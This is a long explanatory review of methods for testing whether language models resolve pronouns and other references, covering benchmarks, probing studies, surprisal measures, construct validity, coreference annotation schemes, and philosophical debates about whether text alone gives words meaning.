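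Three of the six datasets require a model to identify whom a pronoun refers to. In the other three, the text establishes which pronoun a person uses, and the model has to fill in a blank with it, sometimes after a sentence about someone else who uses a different pronoun. Accuracy rose significantly on all six, with an average relative increase of 31% (for example, from 40% to about 52%). Most models still scored only slightly above chance on the datasets where chance can be calculated.

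Part of the gain also comes from the models getting better at answering questions. Five of the six original models had never been trained to follow instructions, including Llama 3.1 8B, which improved by 68%. Llama 3.3 70B, the only original that already followed instructions, gained less on the questions about whom a pronoun refers to and got worse on two of the fill-in sets. Gautam and a second annotator read 720 replies and found that incomplete and ambiguous answers almost disappeared after the extra training. Of 116 answers that had become correct, 78% came with plausible reasoning about the reference, though that reasoning may not have produced the answer.

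Both studies use KnowRef, with quite different results. Porada and Cheung compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to two marked candidates, and the model got 73% of the items right. Gautam's models had to write an answer, which a program then searched for the right name, and most of them only just beat chance. The models and the number of worked examples also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the format alone, but it does show that scores from different studies aren't necessarily comparable just because the dataset has the same name.

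### Answers and probabilities

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, measured the same ability, following where things are and how they change through a text, with and without a question. Their short stories are about a woman tidying her room. In one, she puts a key in a blue basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

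One version of the test is an open question, in which the model completes "The key is in the ..." with a single word. The other version compares the probabilities the model gives to two possible next sentences of the story, one in which the woman later takes the key from the box and one in which she takes it from the wrong place. The model is scored as correct if it gives the true continuation the higher probability, so it never has to answer a question or follow an instruction. People took the open version and a version in which they chose between two options.

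Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 people and excluded those who scored below 50% on a task, leaving 41 for the open questions and 43 for the choice task. Between the first and fourth levels, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% on the open questions and from 89.0% to 76.0% on the choice task. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no clear difference, so the difficulty probably came from the number of things to keep track of. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100% at every level.

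That comparison is a little unfair to the people, who had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, and probably could not look back at it. A model always has the whole story in its input. People taking a SQuAD-style test can also see the passage while they answer, so their scores would presumably fall less as the stories became more complex.

Ai2's open OLMo 2 models come both as base models and in versions trained to follow instructions. Instruction training raised accuracy on the open questions by as much as 52.4 points. It didn't improve accuracy on the read-out, where the smallest model even fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The base models could already tell which continuation fitted the story, but they couldn't give the answer when asked. A score on reading questions therefore partly measures skill at answering questions, as Llama's jump on SQuAD after fine-tuning also suggested.

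However, the size of that effect is specific to these stories. The two versions also have different baselines, since random guessing is right half the time with two continuations but only a quarter of the time with four possible places. The read-out also has a shortcut in the simplest stories, where the wrong continuation names a place that has not appeared in the text, so a model that merely prefers words it has already seen will choose correctly.

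The stories also test reference very little. A key is called "the key" throughout, and "she" can only refer to the one woman in the story. The hard part is remembering where things have moved. When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with made-up words or unlikely things, such as a volcano, accuracy changed by no more than three points, so the models weren't relying on what usually goes in a drawer.

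Other tests of entity tracking have given very different results. Earlier studies gave models lists of numbered boxes and instructions for moving objects between them, and found reliable tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and extensive training on code. On the read-out for the tidying stories, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters matched people. Drożdż and Heilbron think the box task is more like running a program than reading. It also requires the model to list what a box contains, whereas their task tests where one object is. A claim that models of a certain size can or can't track entities is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

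### Surprise at the anaphor

A model's probabilities can also show how hard a reference is for it. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the word before seeing it. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so researchers use a model's surprisal as a stand-in for reading time.

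*Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) applied this to texts that psychologists wrote to study how people resolve anaphors. In one, a mechanic kicks a metal chair, drives home for a tool, and afterwards feels foolish for kicking "the metal furniture". The trip takes ten minutes in one version and two hours in another. People read the anaphor more slowly after the longer trip and are less accurate when asked what the mechanic kicked.

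Five models read such texts: GPT-2-XL, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 12B, Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B. Zhang and colleagues measured the average surprisal of the anaphor and then asked a question about its antecedent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash judging the answers. They looked at six things that slow people down or cause mistakes, and counted how many models followed the human pattern:

| What makes the reference harder for people | Human-like in surprisal | Human-like in answers |
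|---|---|---|
| The title does not mention the antecedent | All five | GPT-2-XL |
| More sentences in between | All five | GPT-2-XL, others in part |
| Greater distance within the story's setting | All except Pythia 12B | Weak or none |
| More time passes in the story | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Weak or none |
| An untypical antecedent, such as a stool for "furniture" | GPT-2-XL | Llama 3.1 8B, with low accuracy |
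| A similar object competes with the antecedent | GPT-2-XL | Weak or none |

Surprisal followed the effects of the title and of distance fairly well, but the models' answers mostly didn't. One reason is that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B answered nearly all the questions in the first experiment correctly, so their scores could differ little between the easier and harder versions. Surprisal can still differ between two items that a model gets right, so it is a useful supplement when a reading test is too easy.

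But a low surprisal does not show that the model has found the right antecedent. "The metal furniture" may be unsurprising only because the words "metal chair" came a few lines earlier. Having human-like difficulty is also different from being skilled. GPT-2-XL, the oldest and smallest of the five models, came closest to the human pattern in its answers, though no one would expect it to be the best reader.

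The experiments are small, with 16 texts in the first and 19 in each of the others, and Zhang and colleagues ran no significance tests. They also rescaled each text's surprisals to run from 0 to 1, so a tiny difference between versions can look as large as a big one. The table is best read as a list of effects worth testing on more texts.

### Looking for reference inside the model

A probing classifier is a small model trained to predict some property from another model's internal activations. If it can identify a pronoun's antecedent from the activations alone, they must contain that information in some form, whether or not the larger model uses it.

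In *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020) trained a probe to use a language model's activations to find a pronoun's antecedent among the 60 tokens before it. They tested two models of about 126 and 151 million parameters. One was an LSTM, a type of network common before 2018, and the other was a transformer, the type behind today's chat models. After training on 4,949 pronouns from OntoNotes texts, the probe was right 75.9% of the time with the transformer's activations and 64.8% with the LSTM's. Always choosing the closest earlier copy of the same pronoun would be right 61.3% of the time, so the LSTM's activations added little.

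With the transformer, the probe almost never matched a singular pronoun with a plural noun phrase. It was right 81.8% of the time when no earlier pronoun referred to anyone or anything else, but 48.6% when another pronoun of the same gender referred to somebody else. That is still well above the 15.7% it would get by choosing among the pronouns at random. Sorodoc and colleagues concluded that such models represent grammar much better than they represent who or what a word refers to, though they do represent the latter to some extent.

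A probe can also be compared directly with a reading test. In *Can Edge Probing Tasks Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) trained two copies of BERT on Quoref. They adjusted the whole model in the first copy and only the output layer that picks the answer in the second. The first reached an F1 of 69.5 on the development questions and the second 10.2. If Quoref requires coreference, the first copy should contain more information about coreference than the second.

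An edge probe, which receives only two expressions and not the rest of the sentence, predicted whether one was the antecedent of the other. It scored 83.1 with the fully trained copy of the model and 81.7 with the other copy, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues then showed that the probing test was poor. A program that memorised the pairs in the training data and guessed on new ones scored 78.1. Always answering "no" would be right 78.3% of the time, because most pairs don't corefer. These high baselines made it hard to show that one model was better than another. On the pairs that do corefer, the best fine-tuned model, which had trained on Quoref, scored 13.3 points higher than the original BERT. On the other pairs it scored 1.2 points lower. They take this as evidence that training on questions improves what a model encodes about coreference, though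 part of the improvement may only be a greater tendency to answer "yes".

A model can answer many of the reading test's questions without using the pronouns. When Ray Choudhury and colleagues replaced every pronoun in the passages with random letters, the fully trained copy still answered 55% of the Quoref questions correctly. The other copy's low score does not prove that BERT lacked the information before training, because its small output layer may have been unable to extract it. If the two measures disagree, we cannot tell which is right until we have checked both for shortcuts.

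### A failure that the questions had missed

Probes are more convincing when they lead to a prediction about the model's answers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) returns to the task with numbered boxes. The text lists the objects in each of seven boxes, then describes changes, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue the sentence.

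Tang and colleagues trained two sets of probes on the activations at that last word. One set predicted where every object in the text was, and it was right less than 30% of the time for CodeLlama 13B, where chance was about 12%. The other predicted only whether an object was in the box in question, and it was right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. They concluded that the model collects the information it needs once the text names a box, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes as it reads. This is quite unlike the discourse model that Jurafsky and Martin describe. But a probe can miss information stored in a form it can't read, so the low score is weaker evidence than the high one.

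The way the models handled removal was stranger. They seemed to attach a mark to the word for the removed object, and the mark made the object less likely to appear in the answer for any box. The original test never exposed this, because each object occurs in only one box, so forgetting it altogether gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 items for each of three situations where the strategy should fail. These are the percentages of items in which the models wrongly dropped the object:

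| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never held it | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one pill | 56 | 27 |
| The text removes a peach and later puts it in another box | 62 | 1 |

When they erased the mark from the activations, the missing pill came back in about three quarters of the failures, so the mark was a large part of the cause. The first situation is less clear than the others, because a person might also assume that whoever wrote "Box 0" meant the box with the hat in it.

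The two pills are the most relevant case for reference. "The pill" refers to a different pill in each box, but the models often treated the two as one. A reading test can easily include such items. If a passage has two letters, one from an aunt and one from a lawyer, and a character burns the lawyer's, a question about what happened to the aunt's letter will expose a model that has confused the two. Most reading questions give each character a different name, so they don't test this.

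### How these models compare with the strongest ones

The largest models in these studies are Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, all from 2024. The models in the probing studies of 2020 and 2021 have fewer than 200 million parameters. All of these studies tested only models far weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026.

The low scores are probably the most out of date. Llama 3.1 70B already kept track of the peach, which CodeLlama 13B lost track of more often than not. Gemini 3 Pro got its high score for understanding "they" on Reddit comments, which are natural text. So the strongest current models may well have closed the gap with systems like Maverick, but somebody would have to rerun Porada and Cheung's comparison to find out. It is harder to guess whether different measures would now agree, because a test can't rank models that all score close to 100%.

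Some of these measures also require access that outside testers often lack. Probing needs a model's activations, and the read-out needs the probability of a sentence that the tester chooses. Both are available for models with downloadable weights, but the companies behind the strongest models don't publish the weights and usually give outsiders little or no access to such probabilities. Outside testers can do little more than ask those models questions and read the answers. That is enough for the two-pills items and Porada and Cheung's choices between marked candidates, so these are the easiest of the checks to add to a reading test of a current model.

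## Judging what a correct answer shows about understanding

Testers who see only a model's answers have to infer that it understands a reference from its correct answer to a question that nobody could answer without knowing the referent. This inference can fail because the question may be answerable without knowing the referent, or because "understands" may mean more than any answer can show.

In one item written for a small test, a model reads "Mark asked Paul for a lift because he had missed the bus" and must say whether Mark or Paul had missed the bus. A model that works out whom "he" refers to will answer "Mark", but a model could also give that answer for other reasons. It could guess, or use a shortcut such as always naming the first person in the text. If Mark and Paul were characters in a well-known film, it could already know the plot. It could also have seen this item, with its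 answer, in training.

### How much a correct answer counts

The tester can compare these explanations by how probable the correct answer would be under each. Suppose a model that follows references gets such items right 95% of the time, since even good readers make mistakes, and a guesser gets them right half the time. The correct answer is then 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times as probable if the model follows references as it is if the model guesses, which is weak evidence that it follows them. If the tester thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand, the chance that the model follows references is now about 66%.

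A second version of the item, "Mark offered Paul a lift because he had missed the bus," changes the referent of "he" to Paul and helps distinguish the reader from the guesser. If the reader's slips are independent, it gets both versions right with probability 0.95² = 0.9025. The guesser does so with probability 0.25, so two right answers favour the reader by 3.6 to 1. They also rule out any strategy that gives the same answer to both versions, such as always naming the first person.

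| Result | Reader | Guesser | Always names the first person | Memorised the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Asked" version right | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Both versions right | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Two unrelated items would distinguish a reader from a guesser as well as the pair does, since 1.9 × 1.9 is also 3.6. The pair is better only at distinguishing a reader from a model that uses cues. Suppose the first person named is the right answer to 80% of the items in a test without pairs. Ten correct answers in a row would favour the reader over a guesser by about 610 to 1, but over a model that uses this cue by less than 6 to 1.

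Pairs do not protect against memorised answers. A model that has seen both versions will always get both right, so testing in pairs even slightly favours memorisation over reading. Porada cites an estimate that up to 30% of the original Winograd schemas may be in the training data of Llama and other models. A model that had memorised 30% of them and guessed the rest would score 65%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 82%, so it would have needed to get about 74% of the others right. Memorisation could therefore explain only part of its score.

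Real models rarely rely only on reading or only on guessing. If two thirds of a test's passages have two characters and the rest have five, a model that is 95% reliable on the two-character passages and guesses between two options on the others would score 80%. A model that is 80% reliable on both kinds would get the same score. Only separate scores for the two kinds of passage would distinguish the models.

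A score on a whole dataset can also be ambiguous. After training on Quoref, a RoBERTa model reached an F1 of 78, against about 93 for people. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues list three explanations for a score like this. Quoref may have taught the model to follow references, the model may have learned this during pretraining, or most of the questions may not require it. They found that a model trained on single sentences could answer half of Quoref's questions, which supports the third explanation, at least for that half. This makes Quoref poor evidence that RoBERTa can follow references, but it doesn't show that RoBERTa can't.

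In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) applied the logic of the flipped pair to the broader question of whether language models are "stochastic parrots", systems that only reproduce patterns in their training text. They described the rules of made-up languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen without giving any examples, and chose rules that made the most familiar-looking output wrong. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can use the meaning of an instruction, but don't claim that the models understand as people do.

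Refuting the view that models only copy surface patterns takes less evidence than supporting a typical claim about reference. A few successes that such patterns can't explain are enough. The claim that a model follows pronouns is usually about how often it does so and in what kinds of text, so supporting it takes many items and a fair sample of texts.

### What a wrong answer shows

In the example above, a reader fails 5% of the time and a guesser 50%, so a guesser is 10 times as likely to answer wrongly. On these figures, a wrong answer is much stronger evidence of guessing than a right answer is of reading. But the 5% includes only reading errors. If misunderstood instructions and badly worded answers raise the reader's failure rate to 20%, the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1.

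Such failures are common. In Drożdż and Heilbron's stories about a woman tidying her room, some base models could tell which continuation fitted the story but couldn't answer a question about it. People also fall well short of 95% on those stories. Across all levels, they answered 75.3% of the open questions and 79.3% of the two-option questions correctly. If 79.3% is the reader's rate, a reader is only 1.6 times as likely as a guesser to give the right answer to a two-option question. The people answered under time pressure, and nobody would conclude from their mistakes that they can't follow where a key has gone.

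Before concluding that a model missed a reference, a tester can ask about the same reference in another way, for example by marking the two candidates and having the model choose. A model that fails on every version probably has trouble with the reference. If it succeeds on one, its failures on the others may be due to how the question was asked.

Inconsistent answers are harder to interpret. Porada gives the example of a model that judges "a person breathing" to be plausible but "a dentist breathing" to be implausible. Resolving a pronoun often depends on such judgments, so a model could pick the right antecedent in one passage and the wrong one when a dentist replaces the person. The models he tested for this date from about 2021, and current ones are surely more consistent. A test that varies such details is still better evidence of understanding than one that doesn't, because most people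 would expect someone who understands the first passage to understand the second as well.

### Tests that define coreference differently

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability, or "construct", that its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to tests of language models and distinguishes several aspects, including content validity and discriminant validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, and it lacks discriminant validity if its scores also reflect other abilities. SQuAD has problems with both as a test of reference, because few of its questions involve anaphora and its scores depend heavily on where an answer begins and ends.

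Checking whether a correct answer shows understanding of context-dependent reference requires a clear, agreed definition of that ability, which many tests lack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review in which Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles and examined 445 that present benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks had contested or unclear definitions of what they were measuring.

Even for coreference, which has long annotation manuals, the rules differ between collections. Porada compared three large ones: OntoNotes, PreCo and Phrase Detectives, which was annotated mostly by players of an online game. In one PreCo text, melting permafrost can destroy "trees and forests", and in the next sentence "trees fall into" holes in the ground and die. Both mentions of trees are generic, meaning they refer to trees in general. PreCo's annotators linked them, but OntoNotes' rules would not normally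 allow the link, and a system trained on OntoNotes doesn't make it.

| Expressions | OntoNotes | PreCo | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trees" and a later "trees", both generic | Usually not linked | Linked | Linked |
| "he" and "the teacher" in "he is the teacher" | Not linked | Linked | Marked, but not as coreference |
| "Abe" and "the chef" in "Abe, the chef" | Marked, but not as coreference | Linked | Marked, but not as coreference |
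| A verb and a later noun phrase for the same event | Linked | Not linked | Not linked |

These differences have large effects on scores. Porada trained copies of one coreference system, LingMess, on different collections and tested them on PreCo. These are the F1 scores, which measure how well the system's clusters match the annotators':

| Part of the PreCo test | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo |
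|---|---|---|
| All expressions | 64.2 | 76.3 |
| Generic phrases | 12.0 | 70.5 |
| Phrases joined by "is", as in "he is the teacher" | 0.8 | 63.7 |

Much of the gap in the first row comes from expressions that the OntoNotes version had learned not to link, rather than from difficulty with unfamiliar texts. About a third of the coreferring expressions in the PreCo test belong to four types that are annotated differently in the two collections. The version trained on PreCo made the opposite error on OntoNotes, linking 1,158 pairs like "he" and "the teacher" when the OntoNotes key contains almost no such pairs.

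An answer key can be unfair even when it follows a shared definition. OntoGUM follows OntoNotes' definition, but a program produced it by converting another collection. In one text, a system linked "itself" to the bed in "the bed itself", and this counted as an error because the key lacks that link.

The ranking of systems can also change from one dataset to another. Of two systems trained on OntoNotes, LinkAppend beat LingMess on four of five other collections but lost on LitBank, by 64.3 to 65.5. LitBank's annotators marked only pronouns and a few categories of things, such as people and places. Porada suggests that this helped LingMess because it tends to mark fewer expressions.

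A reading question can avoid some of these disputes. The answer to "What falls into the holes?" is "trees" whether or not the two mentions corefer. But a correct answer doesn't show whether the model connected them, because "trees" is right next to the verb. Questions converted from annotations still depend on the dataset's definition of coreference. Converting PreCo would produce questions like "Who is the teacher?", which a model can answer from a single short sentence, while converting OntoNotes would not produce such questions.

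Measurement researchers disagree about what would make such a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts two positions. Denny Borsboom considers a test valid if the ability exists and causes the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane judge validity by whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores. Critics, including Borsboom, object that the second approach makes validity so broad that it's hard to say when anyone has established it. The nomological network in the paper's title is a theory of how the ability relates to other abilities and to things people can observe.

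For a small test of reference, Messick and Kane's approach is easier to apply than Borsboom's. Borsboom's requires a tester to decide whether coreference resolution is a single ability, and the three annotation schemes give some reason to doubt that it is. Messick and Kane's requires only evidence for a specific conclusion, such as "this model will rarely confuse the people in a customer's complaint". The generic trees hardly matter to that conclusion, so a tester could leave them out and say so.

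### Defining comprehension before testing it

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, make a similar demand of reading tests in general. They object to tests built around whatever current models find hard, and complain that test makers rarely specify what a reader should have understood. Crowdworkers make this worse because they don't think to ask about essential things that seem obvious to them.

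They propose instead to list the content first, using a "template of understanding" for short stories with four kinds of question: where things are, what happens when, what causes what, and why characters act as they do. Trained annotators then write out the answers for each story. In their example, it is raining, Allie arrives, and Rover runs out of the door. The story continues, "He barked when he felt the rain. He ran right back inside." According to the answers, Rover is in the yard until he runs inside, and it is still raining at the end. The story never states that it is still raining, so that fact couldn't be an answer on a test that accepts only spans of the passage.

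Dunietz and colleagues' template has no separate heading for reference. They expect that a system will need to understand who did what to whom to answer the other questions. For example, a reader who thought "he" referred to someone else would put the wrong character in the yard. They see tests of single linguistic phenomena as useful for finding out why a system fails, but not as the main measure of comprehension.

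Gardner and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that reading is too open-ended for a fixed scheme. A question writer can ask about anything a text contains, including things no template anticipated. Gardner and colleagues concede that restricting the answers, for instance to spans of the text, introduces shortcuts.

Dunietz and colleagues also accept questions as a way of testing, and their template consists of questions, so the disagreement is only about whether anyone can say in advance what the questions should cover. For reading in general, Gardner and colleagues have a reasonable argument that no one can, and the template is only meant as a minimum for stories. But for references within one passage, a tester can go through the text, write down what each pronoun and definite noun phrase refers to, and ask about all of them.

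Testing only hard references would change what the score means. The Rover passage has three uses of "he", all too easy for anyone writing hard questions to include. A test that covers every reference estimates the share that a model follows in such texts, which a test of only hard cases can't do. Dunietz and colleagues have in mind uses such as a legal aid tool that reads a client's account of events, where confusing two people in an easy sentence could be as harmful as failing on a hard one.

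### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Some researchers would deny that even a perfect score on such a test shows understanding. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form (the words of a language without what they are about) "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They illustrate this with an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages and learns to imitate them. Its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help it pick out an actual coconut.

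The argument is about what a system can learn from its training data, so test scores can't refute it directly. It also applies only to systems that learn from text alone. The leading chat models now learn from images too, and whether images provide the missing connection is a separate question.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume without argument that meaning depends on reference. "Justice" has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, yet both terms mean something. People can imagine postage stamps made of glass, or stamps that exist only online. Piantadosi and Hill argue that something is a stamp because of its connection with payment, letters and delivery. Their view, conceptual role theory, holds that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which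 a model can learn from text. They treat reference as one optional part of meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill count success on Winograd schemas among the evidence that models have learned relations between concepts. This is weak support, because Kocijan and colleagues concluded that systems could beat the schemas without reliable common sense. Reading questions also test something slightly different. It is a lasting fact that stamps go on letters, whereas the link between "he" and Mark exists only in one short text. A model needs both kinds of connection to answer many questions about pronouns, so success is some evidence for Piantadosi and Hill's view, but it doesn't show how much of a concept the model has.

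### Whether a model's words refer

Other replies accept that meaning requires reference and argue that models' words may refer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's mind help determine what the speaker's words refer to. In their example, Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. He knows nothing that would distinguish Peano from Gödel, but he uses the name as part of a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. By contrast, ants that happen to trace the same sentence in the sand say nothing about anyone.

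Models learn from text written by that community, so perhaps their use of "Peano" refers to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether a model counts as a member of the community, a question they don't claim to have settled. One obstacle is the role of intentions. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever describe the philosopher Saul Kripke's picture, in which a name passes from speaker to speaker and each new speaker must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who calls a pet aardvark Napoleon doesn't have that intention, so they aren't talking about the emperor.

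Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the intentions that determine what a speaker's words refer to. One of their examples is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." "She" most naturally refers to Maya, but it could refer to Sita, who may need her glasses to see that far. When a person says this, their intention determines which woman is meant, but they argue that nothing determines it when a model produces the same words, and that the model has strictly speaking said nothing.

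They argue against such intentions partly by claiming that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only of the network's initial vector for the word. Later layers add information from the surrounding words, which is how a probe can find a pronoun's antecedent in a model's activations. They could still reply that information about context isn't an intention, and their comparison between human thought and predicting text doesn't depend on this point. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any intention needed for reference must be very slight, perhaps no more than an unconscious intention to be part of a linguistic community.

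Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument concerns the words a model produces, not the text it reads, and it does little to undermine a reading test. When they discuss context-dependent words like "tall", they set aside cases in which a model relies on the user's prompt. A model that answers "Maya" to a question about the passage relies on the prompt in this way, because the passage's author has already settled who Maya is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from models' outputs, so a tester can still learn from the answer which reading the model favoured.

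### Links in the text and links to the world

Researchers disagree on these questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Agreement is difficult partly because "grounding", the usual word for what models supposedly lack, has several meanings. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses five identified by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, including referential grounding, which connects words to things in the world; sensorimotor grounding, which involves perception and action; and relational grounding, which concerns how words relate to one another.

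Mandelkern and Linzen separate "word-to-word" connections, which they expect a language model to be able to learn, from the "word-to-world" connections in dispute. Reading questions test word-to-word connections, such as the link between "he" and "Mark". Piantadosi and Hill can accept that a model makes this link correctly, and so can Bender and Koller, who could add that the octopus in their thought experiment might learn to make it too.

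The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, which Mandelkern and Linzen retell, can be adapted to show why no reading score could settle what a model's words refer to, if anything. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" is made of another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Suppose a passage on both planets reads "Ann filled a glass with water and drank it", and the question is what Ann drank. The right answer is "water" on both planets, although the word refers to different liquids. A model could get full marks on either planet whether its own word "water" referred to H₂O, to XYZ or to nothing.

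Adding more reading questions, even difficult ones, would not change this. Mandelkern and Linzen would look at a model's place in a linguistic community, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would look at whether it has intentions. Piantadosi and Hill would examine how its internal states relate to one another, and the probing methods that researchers already use on pronouns are at least a start on that.
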